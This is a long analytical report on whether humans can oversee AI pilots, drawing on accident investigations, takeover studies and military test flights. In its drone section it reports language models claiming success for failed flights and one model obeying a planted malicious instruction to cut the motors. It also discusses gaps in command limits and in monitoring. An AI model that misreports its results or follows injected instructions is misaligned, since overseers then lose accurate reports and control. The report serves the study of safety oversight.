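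The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. The airspeed readings stopped agreeing, probably because of ice, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The aircraft rolled about eight degrees to the right in two seconds. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls, steered left and pulled the nose up.

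| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:11 | The other copilot said they had lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display became correct again |
| 0:46 | A stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds |
| 1:32 | The left-hand copilot took control, but the other took it back almost immediately |
| 1:37 | The captain returned, with the aircraft at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute |
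| 4:23 | The recordings ended |

The crew had more than four minutes before impact, but much less time to regain control. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and left its flight envelope less than a minute after the disconnection. BEA concluded that by about the two-minute mark, only a very determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered the aircraft.

The copilots noticed the disconnection and acted on it within seconds, but they never completed the diagnosis. Although both said that the speed readings had gone wrong, neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which would have given them a pitch and a thrust setting to hold. Neither mentioned the stall warning.

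Several features of the cockpit made the diagnosis harder. No message stated that the speed readings disagreed. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. A different alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

The stall warning was also misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, made the readings valid again and brought the warning back. At least twice, the pilot apparently responded by raising the nose again.

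Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. But when BEA studied other flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, it found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Designers therefore can't assume that a crew will quickly make the right diagnosis when an alarm sounds.

Much of this could happen again with a learned flight system. If it suddenly disconnected in quiet cruise, the person overseeing it would probably be surprised too, and would have to fly the aircraft while trying to understand the problem. BEA thought the copilots' initial surprise was natural for any crew.

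Other parts of the Air France case apply less easily to learned systems. The crew had an alarm, whereas a learned system may continue its mistake without triggering one. They also took over an aircraft that was flying almost normally, so holding pitch and thrust steady would have given them time. The overseer of a learned system may take over an aircraft that is already heading toward a hazard. But an overseer correcting a misidentified runway probably has working instruments, which the Air France crew lacked at first.

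### How quickly do drivers take over?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of takeovers in cars, with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time ran from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

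Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which is a better way to find out what makes people faster or slower.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s |

Takeover time is partly a choice. Drivers who had more time took longer to take control because they checked their mirrors and adjusted their seating position first. An average of three seconds in an urgent test therefore doesn't mean that three seconds is enough, and a longer average in a relaxed test doesn't mean that those drivers were less able.

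Practice also matters for pilots. Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, so many of the averages include takeovers by people who had just done one. In contrast, a pilot whose system makes a serious mistake once in 33 years will be taking over for the first time when it happens.

The averages also leave out some of the worst cases. If nine drivers respond after three seconds and a tenth crashes without responding, the average takeover time is still three seconds, because the tenth driver has no time to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the extremes, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and that their analysis can't show what time budget would be safe.

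Only 34 of the 520 averages came from tests without a takeover request, the situation most like a cognitive mistake that triggers no warning. Those averages had a mean of 2.40 seconds, slightly shorter than the 2.75 seconds for tests with a request. The tests differed in other ways, so these means don't show that people do better without a warning, and comparisons within the same study suggest the opposite. A stopped car ahead is also much easier to notice than a smooth approach to the wrong strip of pavement.

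Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. The times are probably best read as a guide to how fast an alert person can begin to act. A driver can often brake to a stop, but a pilot has to control height, speed, power and trim while the aircraft keeps moving.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a physical and emotional reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening. An overseer who slowly realises that the lights ahead are blue may be surprised without being startled. A pilot can also be startled by an alarm that they knew was coming.

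In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested how surprise affected 20 airline pilots' stall recovery in a moving simulator. The pilots first practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, including four stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. The researchers caused this stall by adding a strong tailwind, which cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose upwards.

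The pilots knew when one of the stalls would come. For the other, the researchers had told them to expect a demonstration of illusions about the aircraft's movement. Just before this surprise stall, the researchers asked each pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, which drew the pilot's eyes away from the flight displays. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first and half had it second.

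The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had practised it in the same session. Their reports and physical measurements confirmed that the deception increased surprise and, to a lesser extent, startle. The sickness rating also distracted them, so surprise may not account for the whole difference. But an overseer who has come to trust a system may well be looking elsewhere when it goes wrong, so the combination of surprise and distraction is realistic.

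Landman and colleagues describe recovery from surprise as "reframing", which means replacing one understanding of a situation with another. The freight pilot has to stop thinking that the system is flying a good approach before the blue lights make sense. Reframing takes effort, and stress makes it harder. A pilot may also adopt a new explanation that is wrong, as the Air France copilot may have done if he thought the aircraft was flying too fast.

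Pilots may be more likely to be startled on quiet flights than on busy ones, according to *Startle Reflex* in SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety. It adds that a second pilot has little time to recognise the reaction and step in, and may hesitate if the startled pilot is much more senior. Someone overseeing a flight alone has no second pilot to step in.

Training can help people manage the period after the shock. The Flight Safety Foundation reported on a simulator study by Gillen in which success in a high-altitude emergency depended most on identifying the problem correctly. At low altitude, crews' time management was a significant predictor of their performance. Crews with targeted training performed equally well in both situations. A learned flight system can make mistakes at any height, so overseers would need to practise taking time to find the cause when the aircraft is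 high up, and first getting it away from the ground when it is low.

Airlines can fit such training into their existing schedules. EASA describes a trial in which 40 KLM pilots practised a method for managing startle, using the time and simulators available for an ordinary recurrent training session.

Using the method in flight is harder. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots about the "Reset Method", which they use in their work. Pilots felt that it reduced stress and prepared them better mentally. But one reason they gave for not using it was the urge to act quickly, and some found it hard to fit into urgent procedures such as upset recovery. A pause to think can help an overseer at 30,000 feet, but there may not be enough time for one at 450 feet.

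An AI assistant might also guide a startled pilot. The EUROCONTROL work on teaming includes an early prototype that directs a single pilot to the instruments that matter, while the pilot stays in charge. To help someone overseeing a learned flight system, such an assistant would need to locate the runway independently of that system, as a runtime monitor would.

### Why first touch is a poor measure

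A pilot can take the controls quickly and still not recover the aircraft. The Air France copilot said "I have the controls" almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected, so his takeover time would be very short. Martin, Murray and Bates describe another accident in *The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events*, in which the automatic throttle had reduced thrust to idle. The captain took over but left it at idle for nine seconds, and the aircraft did not recover from its stall. They suggest that startle may have contributed.

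A very fast response can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite driving studies in which people who had little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

A better measure is the time until the aircraft reaches a safe path and speed and stays there. Researchers can also measure how much height it lost and how hard the pilot pulled. In the stall experiment, Landman and colleagues recorded whether the stall warning returned after the pilot had begun to recover, because pulling up too soon can cause a second stall. They also recorded the height lost, but cautioned that height loss doesn't always show how well a pilot performed, since a pilot who loses more height may have been avoiding a second stall.

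### Control positions, authority and modes

A learned system can leave the cockpit controls in positions that don't match what the aircraft is doing. In Landman and colleagues' experiment, the simulator moved the trim to 48% of its nose-up limit in three seconds, and every pilot said afterwards that they hadn't noticed. On flight 447, the adjustable tail surface moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. An aircraft in that state may pitch up even when the pilot who takes over isn't pulling back on the controls.

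An autopilot can also hide a problem by correcting for it. If one engine fails, the autopilot may have to hold the controls to one side to keep the wings level, and the aircraft can start to roll when the pilot disconnects the autopilot. Sellen and Horvitz cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that plunged 30,000 feet in 1985 after reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure helped to disorient the pilot.

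One way to fix mismatched controls is to have motors move the cockpit levers as the system flies, so the pilot takes hold of them in the right position. Another is to let software smooth out the difference. Suppose the system is commanding 80% power while the pilot's lever sits at 50%. Switching straight to the lever would cut the power by 30 percentage points. The software could instead set

power = lever position + 30 × (1 − *t*/3)

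for the first three seconds, where *t* is the time in seconds since the handover. If the pilot doesn't move the lever, the power falls gently from 80% to 50%. But a pilot who deliberately closes the throttle would still get 30% power at first, so smoothing can interfere with an urgent correction. Moving levers avoid this problem, though they add weight and parts that can fail.

**Unclear authority** means that people don't know who or what is controlling the aircraft. When the left-hand copilot on flight 447 took control, the other took it back without saying so. The sidesticks made this worse because neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving theirs. A learned system adds another possible source of commands, and a pilot who tries to override it may not know whether it has disengaged.

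The simplest fix is a single action that gives the pilot every control, such as the switch between human and AI control in DARPA's modified F-16. A light and a sound should confirm the change, and the system should not take control back unless the pilot re-engages it. Giving back everything at once increases the pilot's workload, but the trouble Casner's Boeing 747 pilots had with the autothrottle suggests that giving back only the steering can be worse.

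Automatic protection against hitting the ground complicates this rule because it is useful only if it can act when the pilot doesn't. Designers have to decide in advance when it may override the pilot, and pilots have to know those conditions.

**Mode confusion** happens when a pilot thinks the automation is doing one thing and it is doing another. On flight 447, the bars that show a pilot how to steer disappeared and reappeared several times. Before the disconnection, they had guided the crew to hold altitude. They came back in a different mode and at one point indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The crew never called out the change. BEA thinks the bars may have made the pilot's nose-up inputs seem correct.

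The autopilot and automatic thrust stayed off until the crew switched them on again, but the steering bars came back by themselves. BEA questioned whether the bars should return automatically. Keeping them off until a pilot switches them on would remove one source of confusion, and a spoken announcement could draw attention to any mode change that remains automatic.

The same principle applies to what a learned system displays after a handover. If the freight pilot disconnects the system because it has outlined a taxiway as the runway, the outline should disappear or be clearly labelled to show that the system is off. Otherwise the pilot may still follow the outline they have just rejected.

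### Gradual and shared control

Control can pass to the pilot gradually. Software could mix the system's commands with the pilot's, much as Guardrails mixes a pilot's commands with a backup's, and raise the pilot's share from zero to 100% over several seconds. This works well when the pilot and the system are steering for the same place, but it can be dangerous when they are avoiding an obstacle in opposite directions. With equal shares, a ten-degree left turn and a ten-degree right turn cancel out, and the aircraft flies straight at the obstacle. A gradual handover therefore suits a planned request better than an intervention by a pilot who thinks the system is wrong.

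The pilot and the system can also push on the same stick. The pilot feels which way the system is pushing and can override it by pushing harder. This keeps the pilot involved, but when the system is wrong, the pilot has to overcome its force as well as correct its mistake.

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tried to make handovers earlier and smoother by monitoring how much control capacity an aircraft has left. For one control surface, the remaining capacity at any moment is

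*c* = 1 − |*u*|/*u*max,

where *u* is how far the surface has moved and *u*max is its limit. An elevator that has moved 15 degrees out of a possible 20 has a quarter of its capacity left. If damage makes the elevator less effective, the autopilot has to move it further to get the same result. The capacity can therefore fall before the autopilot runs out of control and gives up.

In the first experiment, 15 people, including one pilot, used a joystick to keep a sphere inside a moving circle on a laptop screen. An autopilot did the task until a simulated fault made the aircraft slower to respond. A sound then told the person to take over immediately after the fault, 5.5 seconds later, or 1.1 seconds later, which was when the capacity began to change unusually. Lower numbers are better in both columns below.

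| When people took over | Overall tracking error | Extra error around the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Never (autopilot alone) | 478 | Not reported |
| Immediate alert | 354 | 82 |
| Alert based on capacity | 348 | 26 |
| Late alert | 383 | 216 |

People did better than the autopilot whenever they took over. The capacity alert gave the smoothest handover, though overall tracking was about the same as with the immediate alert. It isn't obvious why waiting a second should help. When three people tried a milder fault, the timing of the alert hardly affected how smooth the handover was.

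In that experiment, a calculation had set the time of the alert, so the participants didn't have to watch the capacity. Ten of them did watch it in a second experiment, which simulated an F-16. One fault cut the effectiveness of the controls to 20% of normal, and a second cut it to 15%. The autopilot kept flying, and each person used a lever to set how strongly it avoided its control limits. A higher setting kept more capacity in reserve but made the aircraft follow its commanded path less closely.

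A person and autopilot together followed the path better than three autopilots working alone. They also kept more capacity in reserve, scoring 1.16 against a target of 1, while the autopilots scored 0.81 to 0.92. The 1.16 came from a version that used only the people's lever settings. In the version that performed best, the software also estimated how severe each fault was, so that version's success can't be credited to the people alone.

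Sharing control in this way may help an overseer who can't fly the aircraft by hand but can adjust its goals. But both experiments used sounds to announce the problem, and nearly all the participants were students, so the experiments don't show whether a pilot would notice a fault from a falling capacity figure during a long flight.

High capacity can also be a misleading sign of safety. In the first experiment, the autopilot alone kept the most capacity in reserve because it wasn't using the controls enough to follow the path. A capacity display would look just as reassuring during a smooth approach to a taxiway instead of the runway.

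### When the overseer is on the ground

A radio link adds a delay to every stage that needs information from the aircraft or a command to it. If the link goes through a satellite 36,000 kilometres above the equator, a signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up and back down. The overseer sees a picture at least that old, and any command takes as long to reach the aircraft, so the minimum total delay is about 0.48 seconds. An aircraft flying at 120 knots covers about 30 metres in that time. Compressing the video and processing the commands add to the delay.

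A half-second delay takes up little of a 40-second budget if the overseer sends one command, such as "climb", but it is a much bigger problem for someone flying by hand. A pilot who sees no response to a stick movement may add more, and the aircraft then overshoots when both corrections take effect. The severe fault in Eraslan and colleagues' first experiment included a delay of only 0.2 seconds, along with a more sluggish response. It is therefore usually safer for a remote overseer to choose a height, heading or manoeuvre and let a conventional autopilot carry it out.

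If the link fails, the overseer can't intervene. In the earlier example, the pilot had ten seconds to diagnose the problem and decide what to do, so a ten-second break in the link would use all of that time. The aircraft needs a plan it can follow alone, such as climbing to a set height, circling at a chosen point, returning to base or landing. It also needs a rule for how long to wait before starting the plan. Every brief interruption could trigger the plan if the wait is too short, but waiting longer also leaves any mistake uncorrected for longer.

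The learned system shouldn't be the only system able to fly the lost-link plan, because the link might fail while it is making a mistake. A conventional autopilot with satellite navigation could fly the aircraft to a holding point without using the learned system's camera. But the right plan depends on the situation. An aircraft close to landing might be safer continuing than climbing into other traffic, unless the learned system has chosen the wrong runway. Air traffic controllers need to know the plan in advance so they can keep other aircraft away.

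An enemy may also jam the link between a military aircraft and its operator. An aircraft that always returns to base when it loses contact is then easy to send home, but if it carries on with its mission, the operator can't stop a bad decision.

An unreliable link can also leave it unclear who is in control. An overseer who sends "turn left" without knowing whether the aircraft received it may send it again or assume that the turn is under way. The aircraft should therefore confirm each command. It should also reject any command that arrives too late, because a left turn that was safe when sent may lead towards another aircraft 20 seconds later.

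## What have test flights shown about human oversight of AI pilots?

Test flights have shown that AI agents can fly a fighter through hard manoeuvres with safety pilots aboard who, according to official accounts, seldom need to take over. The flights haven't shown how well those pilots would notice a wrong decision. No published results come from a flight in which testers planted mistakes and counted how many the pilot caught.

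### Twenty-one flights and an unused switch

The best-known flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme DARPA began in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in a dogfight (close-range air combat). In 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), agents from four developers first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents. The testers had no major problems, though the agents performed somewhat differently in flight than in simulation.

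By September 2023 the programme had made 21 flights, and the X-62A was dogfighting a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) describes how the AI agents defended first, then attacked, then flew nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the two pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI but never used the safety switch during the dogfights.

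That statement covers only the dogfights. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that pilots never had to take control from the AI in the earlier flights either. (The magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, while the Air Force counts the dogfights among them.) When Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat in May 2024, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the test flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

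A safety pilot could not have done much about a late mistake in a nose-to-nose pass. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart and heading straight at each other would meet in 1.1 seconds. Shield AI says the criteria for breaking off a fight included staying at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. From 2,000 feet apart, the jets would have reached that limit in just over half a second. Protection had to come mostly from how the testers trained the agents and planned the pass.

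### Did the human or the aircraft disconnect the AI?

The statement that nobody used the switch leaves open whether the AI stayed in control throughout, because the X-62A's safety trips can disconnect it automatically before the pilot does. Bill Gray, a safety pilot in ACE, described to The Air Current what a trip feels like, so he had presumably experienced some, though not necessarily with an AI flying. The Air Force's and DARPA's public accounts give no count of trips, so readers can't tell from them how often, if ever, a trip disconnected the AI.

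Learned agents flew the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, for three hours in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how testers looked for hazards before the flight by asking how each command or piece of feedback could go wrong. If the aircraft exceeded speed or altitude limits, its computer disabled the agent, levelled the aircraft and gave control to a remote pilot. The agent could also disable itself. The remote pilot could disable it at any time, and test procedures required this if the aircraft exceeded a limit.

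The analysis found that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the agent wasn't in control, which could easily cause mode confusion. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indication.

Bowers and Thomas also found a gap in the software that limited the agent's commands. It capped the size of each command without considering the previous ones, so an agent could have rocked the aircraft in growing swings without any single command exceeding the cap. They judged the protection effective but imperfect, and noted that testers could cover the remaining gaps with extra procedures, though these would make the tests more cumbersome.

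### What zero interventions can prove

Suppose that every flight has the same probability *p* of needing a human intervention, and that flights are independent. The probability of *n* flights in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

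The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 21 flights, the rule gives 3/21, or one in seven, and the exact formula gives 13.3%. If pilots needed to intervene on about one flight in seven, they would have roughly a one in twenty chance of completing 21 flights without intervening.

| Flights in a row without an intervention | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
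| 21 | 1 in 7 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

ACE took about ten months to fly 21 times. At that pace, 30,000 flights would take more than a thousand years.

Even the figure of one in seven assumes repeated trials of one system, and the ACE flights did not meet that assumption. The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over three test periods, and adjusted up to 8 million neural network parameters per agent within a single four-week period. Pilots could also switch between versions of an agent in the air, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. If one version flew only five times, all without an intervention, the exact formula would allow an intervention rate of up to 45%. The changes may well have improved later versions,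 but the calculation can't show that.

Counting dogfights instead of flights would increase the sample size but make the evidence look stronger than it is, because several dogfights on one afternoon, with the same software and the same opponent, are far from independent.

The calculation also gives an upper limit on the rate of interventions, not the rate of mistakes. If the pilots would have caught only half of the AI's serious mistakes, the upper limit for those mistakes doubles to about one flight in four. It counts in the AI's favour that the pilots had little reason to hesitate if something looked wrong, since a needless takeover in a test means little more than repeating the run.

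In combat, human overseers would have more reason to hesitate before taking control. Kendall said in December 2023 that humans could supervise an AI in air combat, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose", because the AI reacts so much faster. He was talking about winning rather than flying safely, but an overseer who believed him would let a doubtful manoeuvre continue for longer than a test pilot would.

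A pilot's intervention doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes six flights in which a learned controller steered a small drone towards a stationary virtual target. In two of them, the pilot switched to another mode just before the drone reached the target, and the drone still passed through it without any stick input.

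The unexpected behaviour came after the drone reached the target. Each training run had ended there, so training had never covered what to do next. In real flight the controller kept going, and in three of the other flights it made an aggressive manoeuvre to get the target back in view. Counting disconnections would have missed those three flights and recorded two problems where there may have been none.

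### How the programme measured trust

ACE's researchers wanted pilots to trust the AI enough to let it fly while they managed the wider battle, but not to trust it more than was warranted. Makers of self-driving cars offered one possible measure, miles driven per disengagement. A briefing published by the FAA (2022) described this measure as a way to build trust, but added that miles alone were not enough and that the operator also had to be engaged.

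Much of the work took place in L-29s, two-seat jet trainers that the University of Iowa had fitted with sensors to record pilots' physiological responses. In early flights, the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out, according to *Automating Flight Control*. The Test Pilot School also ran a trust exercise in simulators in January 2023, and DARPA planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A.

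*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports results from nine pilots in live-flight dogfight scenarios. Each pilot managed a mission while monitoring an agent that controlled the aircraft. The researchers found three possible signs of trust that could be measured in flight: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload. They compared these with the pilots' own ratings of trust.

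These signs alone can't show whether a pilot trusts the agent too much. Seldom checking the agent may be a sensible way to divide attention if the agent is very good, but would be complacent if it is poor. Highland and colleagues left it to future work to separate appropriate trust from too much or too little. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* likewise describes comparing pilots' trust with the AI's real capabilities as the step that would follow ACE's first phase.

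Researchers continued the L-29 flights at Edwards Air Force Base in 2024 with Have Fortitude, a project aimed at developing trust in autonomy, according to Kohler in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*. In a later study partly funded through ACE, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the AI and their other tasks. The pilots flew live combat manoeuvres with agents that only appeared to be in control. With the new system, they did their tasks better, reported less workload and trusted the agents more.

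Better task performance at a lower workload is a real benefit. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because trust should rise only if the AI's reliability warrants it. The experiment measured gaze, workload, task performance and trust, and a pilot could improve on all four while still missing the same AI mistakes as before.

A Canadian project shows that a safety pilot's trust in an automated aircraft can change within a single flight. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews some 200 hours of tests of a light aircraft that can taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. The paper doesn't state whether the software uses machine learning, so it is only indirect evidence about AI pilots. During take-off, the safety pilot kept a hand hovering over the disengage switch. In cruise, the pilot moved the hand away and slowly came to trust the system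 more as it flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot did.

This is sensible, because a mistake near the ground leaves less time to recover. It also means the pilot is least prepared to intervene during the longest part of the flight. The trust ratings are weak evidence, because two pilots and three engineers made them afterwards from videos and flight data. Wang and colleagues also found that pilots sometimes took over taxiing because the system accelerated and braked more gently than they liked, which is another reason not to read every disconnection as a system mistake.

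### Dodging simulated missiles

After ACE, the X-62A flights turned to other tasks. In autumn 2025, students at the Test Pilot School flew Have Remy, a project with Lockheed Martin in which agents tried to evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports about half a dozen flights with at least five agents. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". They took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit, or exceeded the safety parameters.

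Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points. If each was a separate run, the crews took back control about 17 times per flight. They therefore got plenty of practice and usually knew roughly when the next handover would come. An overseer of a mature system would have neither advantage. The accounts don't report how many runs ended because an agent exceeded a safety parameter.

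One manoeuvre surprised the crew. James Wang, an engineer in the front seat, expected the agent to turn left by banking left and pulling the nose up. Instead it banked right and pushed the nose down, making a wide outside turn that ended in a dive. The crew floated against their straps during the turn. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that agents sometimes did things that pilots wouldn't recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile.

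The push may have been a good response to the missile or a bad habit the agent learned in training, and the crew could hardly have told which from the motion alone. They could safely let it continue because the missile was simulated and the safety limits still applied. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin concluded the project had proved that people can safely monitor, understand and control such agents in real time. The flights are much stronger evidence that people can control the agents than that they can understand them.

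The students also gave feedback on new monitoring software that assesses how closely an agent's real flying matches its simulated flying. This could alert an overseer to behaviour that never appeared in simulation. But it wouldn't flag bad behaviour that the agent had already shown in the simulator.

### Live sensors and user-set limits

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran two more programmes on the X-62A. In one, HAVE HEAT, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights but does not give the number of attempts, trips or human interventions. Even if all 27 were independent and none needed an intervention, an intervention rate as high as one in nine would still be plausible under the 3/*n* rule.

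Using a real sensor makes the test more relevant to cognitive mistakes, because an agent can misread what the sensor detects. But the test had only one known target. If there were several aircraft, an agent could fly a smooth intercept towards the wrong one, and a safety pilot watching only speed, height and distance would not notice the mistake.

The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an agent from another company on the aircraft and tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to Kohler. Adjustable limits would have helped the XQ-58A's testers. Bowers and Thomas found that the testers couldn't easily change the speed and altitude at which the aircraft disabled its agent, so they could test the mechanism in flight only by flying to the real limits. With adjustable limits, a crew could set a minimum altitude thousands of feet higher for practice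 and check that the aircraft enforced it. User-set limits also let the overseer decide some of what the aircraft may do before take-off, when there is time to think.

### The switch in the VENOM F-16s

The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind aircraft, but VENOM, a joint programme of the Air Force and DARPA, is converting a group of standard F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. The modified F-16 whose flights DARPA announced in July 2026 is one of them. The conversion kit, which includes the switch between human and AI control, connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software.

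The switch shows who has control, but it doesn't help the pilot decide when to take over. DARPA intends to use the fleet to test several agents at once and eventually to let pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft. A pilot watching four aircraft would have less attention for each, and a cockpit switch returns manual control only of the aircraft the pilot is sitting in. James Valpiani, who ran the work at DARPA, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and whether it is trustworthy in real warfare.

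### A language model with a kill switch

Large language models have also begun to direct small drones. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let models choose commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point", while a conventional autopilot kept the drone stable. Six models flew two small quadcopters in a netted outdoor cage at no more than 2 metres per second. A safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors without going through the model. Twenty-five of the 27 scored flights succeeded.

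Ramos Silva and Burke demonstrated the kill switch on both aircraft, but say they did not test it repeatedly. The demonstrations show that the switch works, but not that a person would notice a mistake in time to use it. The switch also suits a caged drone weighing less than 250 grams far better than an aircraft carrying people.

In their larger set of trials, nearly all of them in simulation, 124 of the 1,037 scored trials failed, and the models reported 62 of those failures as successes. Someone at a ground console who read only the model's summary would have missed half of the failures. In 28 of the 62 cases, the false report could be traced to a message from the software that linked the model to the drone. Often that software had returned "success" when the autopilot accepted a movement command, before the drone had moved.

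Asking a model for confirmation didn't reliably prevent dangerous actions. Before cutting the motors, the software asked the model to confirm by returning a code, and no person saw the request. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the model's input, one model returned the code and cut the motors in all ten of its main trials, each time with the simulated drone on the ground. By contrast, a geofence that the models couldn't alter blocked every forbidden flight in the 62 trials in which a model commanded one.

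The human override also has to bypass the model because models are slow to respond. A typical response took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, and cutting the motors through the model required two responses. With the slowest model, that would take 6.2 seconds, during which a drone flying at 2 metres per second would travel about 12 metres, twice the width of the outdoor cage.

### The testers' case

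Hefron told Defense One that the X-62A tests were meant to show that the team could safely test AI agents in air combat. They succeeded, but they weren't designed to measure how well a pilot catches mistakes. Safety didn't depend on one alert person, because the agents practised in simulation first, the trips guarded the aircraft, and the safety pilots could disconnect the AI without relying on it. This is better than asking a pilot to catch everything, since people are poor at detecting rare failures.

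The trips also made the work faster. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could fly an agent, change it and fly it again within hours without running into safety problems. That speed let people oversee the AI between flights as well as during them. For example, people corrected the agents' overly aggressive gunshot approaches, which may not have broken any limit, without having to spot the problem within half a second.

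Valpiani, who then led the Test Pilot School, defined trust by whether an agent achieves its objectives while following the rules of combat training. Testers can check much of this against recordings after landing, which is more reliable than asking a pilot how confident they felt.

### What nobody has tried

These test flights were unlike a long, dull watch. A dogfight or a missile evasion is short and intense, and the crew knows when it starts. The XQ-58A's flight lasted three hours, well past the point at which Mackworth's watchers had started to miss signals, but a remote pilot, a test conductor, an operator for the AI and a pilot in a chase aircraft shared the work.

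The people monitoring the AI were also unusual. Test pilots choose to look for problems in unproven aircraft for a living, and the XQ-58A's team had been briefed on the unsafe behaviour they might see. A line pilot would probably be worse at monitoring after hundreds of uneventful flights, though nobody has measured by how much.

The largest gap in the evidence still concerns mistakes within the permitted limits. The gunshot example shows that experts can recognise such a mistake over several flights, but not how quickly they would do so during one flight while busy with something else. Researchers could test this in an L-29 by having the agent pursue the wrong aircraft at a safe distance while the overseer managed a mission, and timing how long the overseer took to object. The safety pilot in the other seat would know about the planted mistake and could end the run at any time.

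## Should the human remain the fallback, and what do the rules require?

A human is a good fallback for mistakes they have the time and information to catch, but a machine is better when the pilot is unconscious or has only a second or two to act. The rules don't yet make this distinction. US law holds the pilot responsible for the flight no matter how much of the flying is done by software, and the European Union's rules for AI in aviation are still drafts.

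### The case for human authority

Pilots' unions want a human to make the final decisions. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, accepts AI that supports analysis and improves efficiency. But it insists that humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work.

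The unions' main evidence is that pilots correct many problems that don't appear in accident statistics. *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), from the North American pilots' union ALPA, cites audits of airline flights in which pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of "normal" flights. At that rate, pilots would deal with malfunctions on 2 million of every 10 million flights. If one in 10,000 of those 2 million flights would otherwise have ended in an accident, the pilots prevented 200 accidents.

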